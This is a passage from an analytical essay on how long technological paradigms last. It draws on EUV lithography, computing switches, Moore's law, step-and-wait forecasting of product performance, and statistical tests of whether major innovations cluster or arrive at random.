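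Optimists misjudged EUV too. In August 2004 Intel was preparing to use it in 2009. Lin doubted this in 2007, mainly because the light sources were too weak and the masks too hard to make flat and keep clean. As late as 2013 the laser company Cymer reported passing 10 watts with its source as progress, though a factory needed far more. The Dutch firm ASML bought Cymer that year and spent heavily on the problem. The first products with chips made by EUV went on sale in 2019.

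Lin was right about the delay, but one of his objections rested on an assumption like those of 1978. Manufacturers protect a mask with a thin transparent film called a pellicle. Lin wrote that the mask would be unprotected during EUV exposure because no material is transparent to EUV. Suppliers have since made films thin enough to let most of the light through.

ASML has begun to enlarge the numerical aperture, as lens makers did in the 1980s, from 0.33 in its standard EUV machines to 0.55 in the new ones. If k1 is 0.32, this reduces the smallest feature from 13 nanometres to 8. The depth of focus falls to about 22 nanometres by the formula used in 1978, compared with 7.8 microns for the g-line machines of that time.

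Intel assembled the first commercial high-aperture machine in 2024 and began acceptance tests on a faster model in 2025. In July 2026 it became the first company to ship a high-volume processor made partly with the new machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). In September ASML (2026) counted more than a million wafers processed at Intel, including those for tests and research. Masks are again a constraint because, at today's six-inch size, they let the new machines expose only half the usual area at once. Makers of large chips must either join two exposures or wait for bigger masks.

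A wavelength shorter than EUV would need new sources, mirrors and resists, and it is unclear who would pay for them. Hutcheson (2026), a chip-industry analyst, reports in *Are there no more wavelengths?* that specialists at that year's main lithography conference asked whether EUV was the last wavelength. The proposed successors include printing with helium atoms instead of light. Hutcheson had considered these proposals almost a joke, but was less sure after hearing the talks.

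### A new paradigm or a longer trajectory?

Dosi defined a paradigm by the problems engineers choose, the scientific principles they use and the materials they work with. EUV changed most of the materials and took more than thirty years of separate research, but the problem and the principles are the same. The machine still projects a reduced image of a mask onto resist, the same two formulas describe it, and engineers still improve it by changing the wavelength, the aperture or k1. Chip makers also introduced it one layer at a time, alongside their older machines. On balance this looks more like a long trajectory than a new paradigm, although a lens maker might reasonably disagree, since EUV machines use mirrors instead of lenses.

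The name "extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography" makes it harder to decide whether the method replaced optical lithography or extended it. Until 1993 researchers called it soft X-ray projection lithography. They changed the name partly to distance it from the X-ray machines that had failed, and partly because the new name sounded like deep ultraviolet, which worked. If EUV is classed as an X-ray method, the forecasters who backed X-rays around 1980 had roughly the right successor but were about forty years early. If it is classed as optical, then optical lithography has led chip production since the first commercial aligner in 1962 and has not yet been replaced.

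## How long a technology leads: computing devices and samples of consumer products

The types of switch used in computers, such as relays and vacuum tubes, are easier to tell apart than generations of lithography machines, but estimates of how long each type led vary severalfold depending on the dates chosen.

Engineers have built the switches in computing devices in four ways. A relay uses an electromagnet to move a metal contact. A vacuum tube controls a stream of electrons inside an airless bulb. A transistor controls a current inside a small piece of semiconductor. An integrated circuit puts many transistors on one chip.

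| Device | Invented | First used in a computer | Fastest available | Last new computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 1835 | 1939 | 1940–45 | late 1950s |
| Vacuum tube | 1906 | 1942 | 1945–59 | about 1961 |
| Separate transistors | 1947 | 1953 | 1959–76 | about 1979 |
| Integrated circuit | 1958 | 1961 | since 1976 | still in production |

Tubes took the lead with ENIAC, an American machine finished in late 1945. Transistors took it around 1959, with computers such as the IBM 7090, and integrated circuits in 1976 with the Cray-1 supercomputer. Choosing other machines would move these dates slightly. Counting Britain's secret code-breaking machine Colossus, for example, would put tubes in the lead in 1944.

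The vacuum tube lasted 55 years counting from its invention to the last new tube computers, 19 years counting from the first tube computer, and 14 years counting only the period when tubes were fastest. The same three measures for the relay are roughly 120, 20 and 5 years. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, dates each device by the machines in one sample, which ends the relay's period in 1944, although Fujitsu was still building relay computers more than a decade later.

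The choice of dates can reverse the trend. The relay, vacuum tube, transistor and integrated circuit were invented 71, 41 and 11 years apart, which looks like rapid acceleration. But the time each led in computing grew longer, from 5 years for the relay to 14 for the tube, 17 for separate transistors and 50 so far for integrated circuits.

Each successor also existed long before its predecessor peaked. The tube was 33 years old when the first relay computer ran. Bell Laboratories made the first transistor two years after ENIAC, but transistors did not take the lead for another twelve years. The integrated circuit appeared in 1958, before transistors had overtaken tubes.

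Lee de Forest invented the tube to detect radio signals, not because relay computers were failing. Bell Laboratories developed the transistor because it wanted better amplifiers and switches for telephones. The integrated circuit comes closer to Kuhn's order of events, since its inventors wanted to avoid wiring thousands of separate parts together by hand.

### The falling cost of a computation

Most buyers cared more about what a calculation cost than how fast it was. Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, starting with pencil and paper. One unit of computing power is roughly that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80.

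The tests used to rate machines changed over time, from simple addition to suites of demanding programs, so the index links several measures end to end, which could have introduced a large error. As a check, Nordhaus had an ordinary Dell computer do a long run of additions and multiplications. It was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the index.

Between 1850 and 2006 the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion after inflation. A statistical test placed the break in the trend at 1944, and nearly all of the fall came after that year. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were only about ten times as fast as a skilled clerk. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best local operator of an electric calculator in four of five events.

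Nordhaus estimated a separate rate of decline for each period. Converted into the time the cost took to halve, they look like this:

| Period | Time for cost to halve (years) | Devices in the fastest machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 1.5 | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–65 | 1.6 | Tubes, then transistors |
| 1965–75 | 1.9 | Transistors |
| 1975–85 | 3.2 | Integrated circuits |
| 1985–95 | 0.9 | Integrated circuits |
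| After 1995 | 1.1 | Integrated circuits |

Computing costs fell most slowly in the decade after integrated circuits took the lead, and fastest in the next decade, when no new device arrived. If progress had slowed as each device neared its ceiling and revived with its successor, costs should have fallen fastest soon after each change of device.

Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. Part of it may come from the sample, because the median machine of the 1980s had half the memory of the median machine of the 1970s, which suggests that small personal computers had changed the mix. But the later acceleration is too large to dismiss as an effect of the sample. Nordhaus found it provocative that three decades of such rapid growth came from improving one basic technology. The computers' stored-program design dates from the 1940s, and their processors descended from an Intel chip of 1971.

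### Kurzweil's envelope curve

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, found a much smoother pattern. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted calculations per second per $1,000 for 49 machines built across the twentieth century. He divided them among five "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He used the word more loosely than Dosi, to mean any method of solving a problem. Each paradigm followed its own S-curve over time, but the envelope curve rose faster than an exponential. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

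Kurzweil attributed this to feedback. Better computers help engineers design even better ones, and falling costs attract more money. When one paradigm nears its limit, another takes over and keeps the growth going.

A series of flattening curves can add up to steady growth. If each new device has a ceiling 100 times higher than the last, and reaches it 15 years after its predecessor peaked, the envelope grows by an average of 36 per cent a year, however much each curve flattens. If the next device takes 30 years instead, average growth over that period drops to 17 per cent.

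The exponential trend therefore depends on the spacing between successive technologies and the ratio between their ceilings. Extending the envelope into the future assumes that both will continue, but the old curves don't guarantee that.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked, in Edge's *Postscript Re* (2000), whether such trends predict anything or only connect arbitrarily chosen milestones. He saw science as advancing in bursts, with rapid progress in physics around 1900 and in biology a century later.

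Kurzweil's first period, from 1910 to 1950, illustrates the problem. It includes the break that Nordhaus found in 1944, and a single line drawn across it can make a long flat stretch followed by a sudden drop in cost look like steady doubling. Nordhaus's regression shows almost no fall in cost before 1945. The prewar data are poor, with estimates for the same machine differing by as much as a factor of three, but the two accounts clearly conflict even so.

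Kurzweil's projection also changes its measure in 2000, when it starts counting the simpler calculations that neural networks use. He estimated that these cost at most a hundredth as much as conventional calculations, a difference equivalent to about six years of progress.

Under that projection, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2023. Kurzweil put that power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that sold for about $1,600 that year, performed roughly 8 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second, or 7 × 10¹⁴ at very low precision. Per dollar, it fell short of the forecast by a factor of 50 to 400. At one doubling a year, that is a delay of six to nine years. This is respectable for a forecast made 22 years ahead, but not accurate enough to call the trend a law.

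Kurzweil wrote that the time between paradigm shifts was halving every decade, but the integrated circuit has already led for nearly three times as long as separate transistors did. Using similar reasoning, the historian Michael Bess calculated in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that if each cycle takes half as long as the one before, the fifteenth would arrive in about 27 years and last roughly eight hours.

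### Moore's law, from 1965 to 2026

The most famous part of the envelope is Moore's law, which began in 1965 when *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, to predict the next ten years of the chip business. Moore plotted the number of components on a few chips, from a single transistor in 1959 to some 50 or 60 components in 1965, and saw that it had doubled every year. He extended the line to 1975 and got about 64,000 components per chip.

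*Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) compares the forecast with what happened. The most complex chip of 1975, a type of memory chip called a charge-coupled device, had about 32,000 components, so the forecast was off by one doubling after ten years.

In 1975 Moore also worked out where the growth had come from. Larger chips and finer lines together accounted for a little over half of it. He credited the rest to "cleverness", meaning better ways of packing components into the available space. The new memory chip had no wasted space left, so better packing could add no more growth. With only two of the three sources left, growth would have to slow, and Moore predicted a doubling every two years.

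But Moore moved his forecast of the slowdown back to about 1980 because he knew that Intel was preparing two denser memories of the same type. Engineers then discovered that stray particles from the chips' own packaging could erase stored data. The new memories never went on sale, and the slowdown came immediately. Moore's forecast would have been better if he had relied on his calculation alone.

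This case supports the objection that a smooth total can hide uneven parts. In 1975, only someone who had split the growth in the number of components into its causes could have predicted that a large part of that growth was about to stop.

By 1995 Moore was more worried about money than about physics. A typical production tool had cost $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. On its existing trend, the chip industry would make up 1 per cent of world output by about 2005 and all of it by mid-century. Moore doubted that it could grow much beyond 1 per cent, and in 2025 its sales were about 0.7 per cent. He also doubted that conventional lenses would work well at 0.18 micron, but they were later used to make much smaller features.

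People have since stated Moore's law in many forms. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* reports that Intel's first processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, a doubling about every two years. The economist Arnold Kling discusses the researcher Ilkka Tuomi's argument that the data often fit a doubling time closer to three years than to the popular eighteen months. Over thirty years, performance would grow about a million times if it doubled every eighteen months, but only about a thousand times if it doubled every three years.

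Whether Moore's law still holds in 2026 depends on what counts as a chip. Nvidia's A100 processor, released in 2020, had 54 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Its 2026 successor, Rubin, has 336 billion on two large pieces joined in one package. The number of transistors per package doubled every 2.3 years, close to Moore's revised rate, while the number per piece of silicon doubled every 3.7 years.

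Other parts of the trend have slowed much more. Clock speeds have risen little since the mid-2000s. Memory cells in the chip maker TSMC's 3-nanometre process are about the same size as in its 5-nanometre process, and wafers have become more expensive with each generation. The cost per transistor, which was central to Moore's argument in 1965, has therefore fallen much more slowly since the early 2010s.

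Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed it. Flash memory makers now stack cells more than 300 layers high. Kurzweil could count this as the sixth paradigm, though most engineers would still class the chips as integrated circuits, which are his fifth.

### Long waits and sudden jumps

Computing is one industry, and people chose to study it because its progress was spectacular. The marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tried to avoid this selection bias by tracking every rival technology in a market, including the failures. Their 2004 paper, *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution*, examined 23 technologies. Their better-known 2005 article covered 14, in four markets: computer storage, monitors, printers and data transfer.

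They defined a technology by its scientific principle, so liquid-crystal and cathode-ray monitors count as two technologies, while a better cathode-ray tube is only an improvement. They measured performance by the best product on sale each year, on the attribute that mattered most to ordinary buyers, which for monitors was resolution.

Most of the technologies departed from Foster's diagram, in which each new technology traces one S-curve against time, starting below the old technology and crossing it once. Performance stayed flat for years and then jumped, and the paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once or never crossed.

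*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) used a later and larger dataset to estimate the average length of these flat stretches and the average size of the jumps between them for 25 technologies in six markets. Some of the results appear below, with the jumps converted from logarithms.

| Technology | Measure | Average wait (years) | Average jump |
|---|---|---|---|
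| Incandescent lamp | Light per watt | 19.7 | 1.1 times |
| Gas-discharge lamp | Light per watt | 14.0 | 1.3 times |
| Optical storage | Data per square inch | 10.8 | 3.6 times |
| Laser printer | Dots per square inch | 5.2 | 2.3 times |
| Cathode-ray monitor | Pixels per square inch | 3.6 | 1.5 times |
| Liquid-crystal monitor | Pixels per square inch | 3.3 | 1.6 times |
| Fibre optics | Transfer speed | 1.9 | 8.9 times |
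| Magnetic storage | Data per square inch | 1.3 | 1.4 times |

On these averages, optical storage that had not improved for eight years was about three years from more than tripling, although a manager who had watched it over those eight years would have had good reason to think it had reached its limit.

A temporary lead could be just as misleading. Liquid-crystal monitors first beat cathode-ray tubes on resolution in 1996, but the tubes regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Sony kept investing in tubes during this period and eventually had to form a joint venture with Samsung to make liquid-crystal screens.

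Some of the steps come from measuring the best product on sale, which improves only when somebody launches a better one. Even steady progress in the laboratory would therefore appear as steps. This could explain flat stretches of a year or two, but not a flat stretch of twenty years. The records of older technologies are probably also thinner, which would make their flat stretches look longer. Sood and colleagues had usable data for 804 of 901 technology-years and treated the rest as missing.

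Defining technologies by scientific principle has a larger effect. Separate transistors and integrated circuits work on the same principle, so they would share one row in the table of computing devices, and semiconductors would have led since 1959. Ferrite heads, thin-film heads and every size of disk drive would belong to magnetic storage. Technologies defined this broadly naturally last a long time and go through several spurts.

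### How often newcomers win

*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010), which directly challenges Christensen, uses the same definition. It follows 36 technologies for an average of about fifty years each, in seven markets: the original four plus lighting, music recording and painkillers. It records whether each new technology performed better or worse than the leading one when it entered the market, and whether the firm that introduced it already sold products there.

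They then distinguished three events that other writers had treated as one: a new technology outperforms the old one, a firm using it overtakes the market leader, or its products outsell the old ones. By their count, none of these happened with 16 of the 36 technologies, 12 only outperformed the old technology, and 8 outperformed it and also led to the market leader being overtaken.

Established firms introduced 53 per cent of the technologies that performed worse than the leading technology when they entered, and only 12 per cent of these technologies were cheaper than the leader. This differs from Christensen's account, in which outsiders enter with something cheap and inferior. Outsiders that entered with an inferior technology were responsible for a quarter of the cases in which a leading firm lost its lead. Consistent with Christensen's account, new technologies with a lower price were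 more likely to win, although few had one.

Sood and Tellis based their conclusions about the fall of firms on a statistical model with half a dozen explanatory variables and only about eight falls, which is very little data for so many variables. They checked the model by leaving out each technology in turn and predicting its fate from the others. The average error in the predicted date ranged from about seven months to six years, depending on the type of event and the information used.

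The two sides also counted different things. All five disk-drive successions that Christensen attributed to entrants took place within magnetic storage, so Sood and Tellis would not count any of them. Their results show that outsiders with inferior products seldom replace a technology with one based on a different scientific principle, but provide little evidence about how often such outsiders win with a new design, which was Christensen's main subject.

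The risk that a leading firm would fall peaked about ten years later than the risk that its technology would fall behind on performance, which may be the most useful finding for measuring how long a technology leads. Incandescent bulbs outsold more efficient lamps for decades. Losing the performance lead was also seldom permanent, since technologies regained it four times, twice in lighting and twice in computer memory. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated for almost twenty years, fell behind arc lamps and then overtook them again.

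### Step and Wait

If progress comes in jumps, a forecaster might do better by predicting the jumps than by fitting a smooth curve. Sood and colleagues built a model called Step And Wait to do this. One half estimates how long a technology will stay flat and the other how far it will then jump. Leaving aside adjustments for things like the number of rival technologies, the first half reduces to

expected wait = (a + sum of past waits) / (b + number of past waits)

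where a and b come from the whole set of technologies. Suppose a is 6 and b is 2. A new technology with no history then has an expected wait of 3 years. One that has already waited 10 years and then 14 has an expected wait of 30 / 4, or 7.5 years. The longer a technology's own record, the less the others count.

The model was tested by withholding the last five years of data for each technology and comparing its forecasts with those of eight rival models. The exponential curve represented both Moore's law and Kryder's law, under which the density of disk drives doubles every 13 months. The Gompertz curve is S-shaped, like the logistic. Errors are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.13 is an error of about 14 per cent and 0.45 is an error of about 57 per cent.

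| Method | Median error | Median error with added variables |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | not applicable |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The added variables include the year a technology appeared, its order of entry and the number of its rivals. Step And Wait had the lowest median error in both columns and was best, or tied for best, for 10 of the 25 technologies.

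Outside integrated circuits, only fibre optics and wireless grew at roughly the rate Moore's law implies. Magnetic storage doubled every 28 months, close to the rate Christensen had found for disk drives and less than half as fast as Kryder's law predicts.

But assuming that performance would not change came second among the methods without added variables. The five-year test was shorter than many of the waits in the sample, so performance often had not changed by the end of it. For five technologies, including optical storage and copper wire, Step And Wait's error was zero, probably because their performance stayed flat and the model correctly predicted no change. When performance did change, the model often missed it. For LED lamps, laser printers and fibre optics, its forecasts were off by a factor of three or more. On a second measure, which divided each error by the level of performance,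 Step And Wait with the added variables only tied with the ordinary curves.

Sood and colleagues also concluded that newer technologies improve faster than older ones. Their choice of measures may partly explain this result. Data transfer speed has far more room to grow than a lamp's light output, which is limited by the electricity supplied, and most of the data technologies are newer than most of the lamps. They did find that technologies in the same market tend to behave alike.

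They suggested that General Motors, which spent more than a billion dollars on fuel cells, might have learned from their model that lithium-ion batteries were about to leap ahead. The test gives little support for this. Their battery market contains only fuel cells, flow cells and galvanic cells, and lithium-ion belongs with lead-acid in the last group, which they date to 1780. The model's forecast for galvanic cells had an error of zero for 2005 to 2009, when Tesla was putting its first lithium-ion cars on the road, but General Motors could not have used it to choose between kinds of galvanic cell.

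## Do new paradigms arrive at random? Two centuries of major innovations

Step And Wait forecasts a technology's next jump from the waits before its earlier ones. Forecasting how long a paradigm will last requires a similar rule for the waits between paradigms, and economists disagree about what that rule would be. One hypothesis is that breakthroughs arrive independently of one another, so the time since the last one doesn't help predict the next. The other is that people look for a new approach when the old one stops yielding returns, which would make a successor more likely as a paradigm ages. Most tests of these hypotheses use lists of "basic" innovations, those important enough to found or transform an industry.

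### What chance alone looks like

The standard model of independent arrivals is the Poisson process. Events occur at some average rate, and one event neither hastens nor delays the next. If the average is λ events a year, the probability of exactly k events in a year is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If innovations arrived at random, at an average of two a year, a typical century would have 14 years with none, 27 with one, 27 with two, 18 with three, 9 with four and 5 with five or more. Chance alone would produce both barren and crowded years, so neither is by itself evidence of a historical cause.

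If new paradigms arrive at random, one every 25 years on average, the chance of a new one within the next ten years is 1 − e^(−10/25), or 33 per cent. It is still 33 per cent if the last one arrived 60 years ago. Anyone forecasting AI from an average arrival rate has to assume that the time since the last paradigm makes no difference. A third of the gaps between paradigms would be shorter than ten years, and about one in seven would be longer than fifty.

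The rate itself can drift upward, for example because the number of researchers grows. Arrivals then become more frequent but remain independent.

### Schumpeter's waves and Mensch's depressions

In the 1920s the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratieff described waves of about fifty years in prices and output. In *Business Cycles* (1939), the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter attributed them to innovation. In his account, a radical innovation earns its pioneers a temporary monopoly, and the economy grows quickly as imitators rush in. Then profit margins shrink and growth slows.

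In Schumpeter's account, a single innovation could start a wave if it was radical enough, and waves could vary in length. Later writers credited him with the claim that unrelated major innovations come in clusters about fifty years apart, but Silverberg (2003) argues in *Long Waves* that he never made it.

The economist Simon Kuznets reviewed Schumpeter's book in 1940. *Cycles in basic innovations* (De Groot and Franses, 2005) summarises his main objections. Kuznets thought that Schumpeter's explanation required clusters of radical innovations, but that Schumpeter had neither shown that they existed nor explained convincingly why they would. Kuznets also doubted that innovations could produce a regular wave if they arrived irregularly and spread at very different speeds.

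In 1975 the German economist Gerhard Mensch reported that inventions were spread more randomly over time than innovations, the first practical or commercial uses of inventions. He inferred that firms neglect new inventions in good times, because existing products earn enough, and develop them only when a depression leaves no better choice. This became known as the depression-trigger hypothesis.

Jacob Schmookler, an American economist, had found that inventive activity follows growth in demand, which seems to contradict this. But Schmookler counted patents, most of which cover small improvements, so Silverberg suggests both could be right.

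John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete criticized Mensch's data in 1981. Many of his cases came from a 1958 book by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, who had not intended them as a representative sample and were more interested in invention than in innovation. Clark and colleagues found weaker clusters, mostly at the start of an upswing. They also argued that an innovation affects the economy when it spreads, which may be many years after it first appears.

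That delay can make a depression look like the cause of innovation when it is not. Silverberg and D. Lehnert found that innovation predicted productivity growth 20 to 30 years later but had almost no correlation with productivity growth at the time. In a fifty-year wave, a lag of 25 years is half the cycle, so a burst of innovation that eventually produced a boom would fall in the slump before it.

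Silverberg and Lehnert also built a model economy in which innovations arrived at random and affected output but were not affected by it. Innovation in the model still correlated strongly with the waves in output, and the pattern appeared to confirm Mensch's hypothesis (Silverberg 2005, *When is a Wave a Wave?*). Even a perfect list of innovation dates would therefore not be enough to show that depressions trigger innovation.

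### How falling returns could start a search

Falling returns could prompt a search for something new even without a general depression. *Long Waves and Short Waves* (Jovanovic and Rob, 1990) models a choice between refining past discoveries and looking for a major new one. The outcome depends on people's beliefs about what remains to be found and on the cost of a new discovery relative to a refinement. Periods of discovery and refinement alternate only for an intermediate range of these values.

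Olsson (2005), in *Technological Opportunity and Growth*, treats the scope for improvement as a resource that people can exhaust and renew. Growiec and Schumacher (2012), in *Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence*, write the core of the model as two equations:

change in knowledge = incremental innovations

change in opportunity = radical innovations − incremental innovations

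Just after a breakthrough, opportunity is plentiful and entrepreneurs earn good profits from incremental improvements. Each improvement uses up some of this opportunity, so profits and growth fall. Radical innovation is expensive and risky, and Olsson (2001), in *Why Does Technology Advance in Cycles?*, argues that it becomes worthwhile only when opportunity is nearly exhausted and improvements are no longer very profitable. Researchers then combine existing knowledge with chance discoveries that had no use when they were made. This creates new opportunity, and the cycle restarts.

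In Olsson's model, all researchers switch at once because the number of innovations of either kind is proportional to the number of people working on it. Growiec and Schumacher assume instead that each additional researcher contributes less than the last, so both kinds of work continue at the same time, although effort can still swing between them.

Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2006), in *Research Cycles*, apply the same idea to scientific fields. Without the part of their model that deals with citations, the value of one more paper in a field is

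value = potential − β × ln(papers so far ÷ initial number of papers)

where β sets how quickly the field wears out. Founding a field takes longer than adding a paper to an old one, and its founders don't know its potential in advance. The expected value of the same amount of time spent founding a field is therefore the average potential multiplied by a factor below 1.

Suppose the average potential is 8, the factor is 0.5 and β is 2. Time spent founding a field is then worth 4. Researchers stay in a field with a potential of 10 until it has about 20 times its initial number of papers, at which point one more paper is also worth 4. They leave a field with a potential of 6 when it has 2.7 times its initial number.

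Whether this leads to cycles depends on how much follow-up work the new fields attract. If each year spent founding fields creates less than a year of follow-up work in the next period, the split between the two activities becomes steady. Now suppose it creates a year and a half, and half of all researchers are founding fields. In the next period, three-quarters of researchers do follow-up work and only a quarter found fields. Over the following three periods, the share founding fields goes to 63, 6 and then 91 per cent. After that there is more follow-up work than researchers to do it, and nobody founds a field until the existing ones are exhausted.

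This overall pattern does not depend on chance, but the length of one cycle barely helps predict the length of the next. Irregular dates are therefore compatible with induced search. Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2010) later presented the model as a rigorous foundation for Kuhn's theory, although it contains no anomalies. Researchers in the model leave a field that still works because a new one offers better returns.

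### What the counts show

Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, combined two older lists of innovations to test for clusters. They counted each innovation once and used the earlier date where the lists disagreed. They then fitted Poisson regressions, which estimate how an arrival rate changes over time, and tested several precise definitions of clustering.

In a Poisson process, the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean. Silverberg and Lehnert had already found that the arrival rate of basic innovations rose by between 0.5 and 1 per cent a year, and that even after allowing for this rise, the counts varied more than a Poisson process would predict, which is called overdispersion. For example, if a coin toss decides whether each year's rate is one or three, the mean is still two but the variance is three. An average century then has about 21 years with no innovations,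 compared with 14 at a constant rate of two, and 9 years with five or more, compared with 5.

Silverberg and Verspagen found that a model with this kind of random variation in the rate fitted the data better than a pure Poisson process. Their tests showed no regular period, no persistence of clusters from one year to the next, and no sign that one innovation set off others. Overdispersion was the weakest of their definitions of clustering and the only one the data supported. They concluded that writers who attributed long waves to clusters of innovations had claimed more than the evidence justified.

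Overdispersion is compatible with both hypotheses. The statistics tutorial *Negative binomial regression* gives two general causes: the rate varies for reasons the analyst has not measured, or one event makes another more likely. Falling returns could be one unmeasured reason, since they would raise the rate when many industries needed something new. Other possible reasons include wars, changes in research funding, or a compiler who knew some decades better than others.

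The lack of a regular period doesn't rule out induced search either. Suppose each of fifty industries replaces its main technology every 20 to 30 years, just as the old one wears out. If the industries aren't synchronized, a combined list will contain about two innovations a year at nearly random dates. Induced replacement should make the gaps between innovations within one industry more even than chance would, but the combined list hides this.

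### Five cycles in the same list

De Groot and Franses used Silverberg and Verspagen's list, which has between zero and eight innovations for each year from 1764 to 1976. They reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. Apart from the cycles, the fitted trend rose from about 0.3 innovations a year in the 1760s to 2.8 in the 1970s.

To find the cycles, they fitted one regression for every length from 1 to 66 years and chose the five lengths where the fit peaked. They then put all five into one model and tested each, but as if the lengths had been fixed beforehand. A simple and rather harsh correction is to multiply each p-value by 66, the number of lengths tried.

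| Cycle (years) | Chance of so strong a result without a real cycle | Upper limit after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8% | 54% |
| 13 | 11% | 100% |
| 24 | 0.5% | 30% |
| 34 | 34% | 100% |
| 61 | 0.01% | 0.7% |

The 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant even before the correction, and only the 61-year cycle remains significant after it. But 213 years contain only three and a half cycles of that length. De Groot and Franses also assumed steady percentage growth in the arrival rate, whereas Silverberg and Verspagen found that a more complicated trend fitted better. The 61-year cycle may partly reflect the difference between these trends. The Poisson model does not allow for any remaining overdispersion, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

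The 61-year cycle gives Mensch's hypothesis little support. The table compares the cycle with the low points of Kondratieff's waves, using the dates that de Groot and Franses adopted.

| Economic low point | Nearest turning point in innovation |
|---|---|
| 1790 | Low, 1788 |
| 1848 | Low, 1849 |
| 1893 | High, 1880 |
| 1940 | High, 1941 |

Innovation was low in the first two slumps and high around the last two. De Groot and Franses found this reversal surprising and suggested studying it further. But the 150 years from 1790 to 1940 contain three economic waves and only about two and a half innovation cycles. Two unrelated cycles of these lengths that started together would end up opposed, as these did.

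The economic waves may not be regular cycles. Silverberg points out that if a series fluctuates irregularly on all time scales, its strongest apparent cycle will be about half as long as the record. Economists with 100 to 150 years of statistics would then find cycles of 50 to 60 years.

### Lists made in hindsight

Every such list depends on someone deciding later which innovations were basic. Experts recognise a radical innovation partly by knowing what it led to, so they may leave out recent ones whose effects are still unclear and old ones that people have forgotten. Both omissions change the trend. The lists also weight every entry equally, although a few innovations transformed whole economies.

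Dating innovations is as difficult as selecting them. An innovation's invention, first working model, first sale and rapid adoption can be decades apart, and moving its date by ten years can move it from a boom to a slump. Silverberg and Verspagen's rule of using the earlier date prevents them from choosing dates to suit a theory, but it cannot correct a bias that the older lists share.

The lists also leave out failures, so they don't measure how many firms tried something radical. A depression might lead a hundred firms to try, and a boom only ten, but if two succeeded in each period, the lists would show two innovations for both.

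### Perez's five revolutions

Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan scholar of technology and economic development, groups innovations into linked systems instead of counting them. *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (Perez, 2009) defines a technological revolution as a set of interdependent breakthroughs that can also transform the rest of the economy. Its "techno-economic paradigm" is the shared model of how to use the new technologies well, including in old industries. Perez chose the name to connect with Dosi's term.

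| Starting event | Year | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|
| Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford | 1771 | – |
| Test of the *Rocket* steam locomotive | 1829 | 58 |
| Carnegie's steel plant in Pittsburgh | 1875 | 46 |
| Ford's first Model T | 1908 | 33 |
| Intel's microprocessor | 1971 | 63 |

Perez rejects the idea that individual innovations appear at random. For example, computers create demand for better chips, and better chips make new kinds of computer possible. The opportunities within such a system eventually run out. Household electrical appliances began with the refrigerator and the washing machine and ended with the electric can opener and carving knife. This resembles Olsson's mechanism, except that the opportunities belong to a whole family of products.

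Perez also focuses less on when innovations first appear than on how each technological revolution spreads. That spread depends on new infrastructure, skills and regulations. Unlike Kondratieff and Schumpeter, she does not try to explain waves in total output. Her approach partly answers Kuznets, because a revolution can have a large effect without dozens of unrelated innovations arriving together.

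The five dates are more evenly spaced than random dates would usually be. If the first and last dates are fixed and the other three fall at random between them, all four gaps are at least 33 years only about 4 per cent of the time. But Perez chose the dates in hindsight, and anyone dividing history into successive ages will tend to merge revolutions that come close together. Dating steel from Bessemer's process of 1856 and cars from Benz's of 1886 instead gives gaps of 58, 27, 30 and 85 years. With random dates, all four gaps would be at least 27 years about 10 per cent of the time.

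Other research partly supports the idea of a slow rhythm in infrastructure. According to Silverberg, studies of transport and energy systems found that each system often took about fifty years to spread and appeared about fifty years after the previous one. Other technologies spread faster and appeared at less regular intervals. One simulation linked the length of economic cycles to the lifetime of the equipment that each innovation requires. If that is right, the rhythm may depend more on how long railways and power stations last than on how often people have new ideas.

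### Data that could separate the hypotheses

Both hypotheses could be partly true, because falling returns may determine how many people search while luck determines when one of them succeeds. If ten teams each have a 2 per cent chance of a breakthrough every year, one will come about every five years on average. With thirty teams, the average wait falls to 20 months. Breakthroughs would still arrive at random, but at a rate that depended on the returns from the old technology.

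To separate the two explanations, researchers would need yearly records of many technologies' returns to effort, in both absolute and percentage terms, and of everyone looking for a replacement, including those who failed. They could then compare industries in the same year. If falling returns induce search, more people should start looking for alternatives where returns are falling than where they are rising. If breakthroughs arrive independently of the old technology's condition, they should be equally likely in both groups, whether the technology is five years old or fifty.

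To avoid hindsight bias, researchers would have to choose the technologies from sources written at the time, such as research budgets and trade journals, and record what engineers expected. Work on the turbojet began while piston engines were improving quickly, and disk-drive firms started on thin film before the older components reached a plateau. Both searches would look spontaneous to someone who considered only measured returns, but forecasts that the older technology would reach a limit probably helped prompt them.

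## The rise and decline of scientific fields in publications and citations

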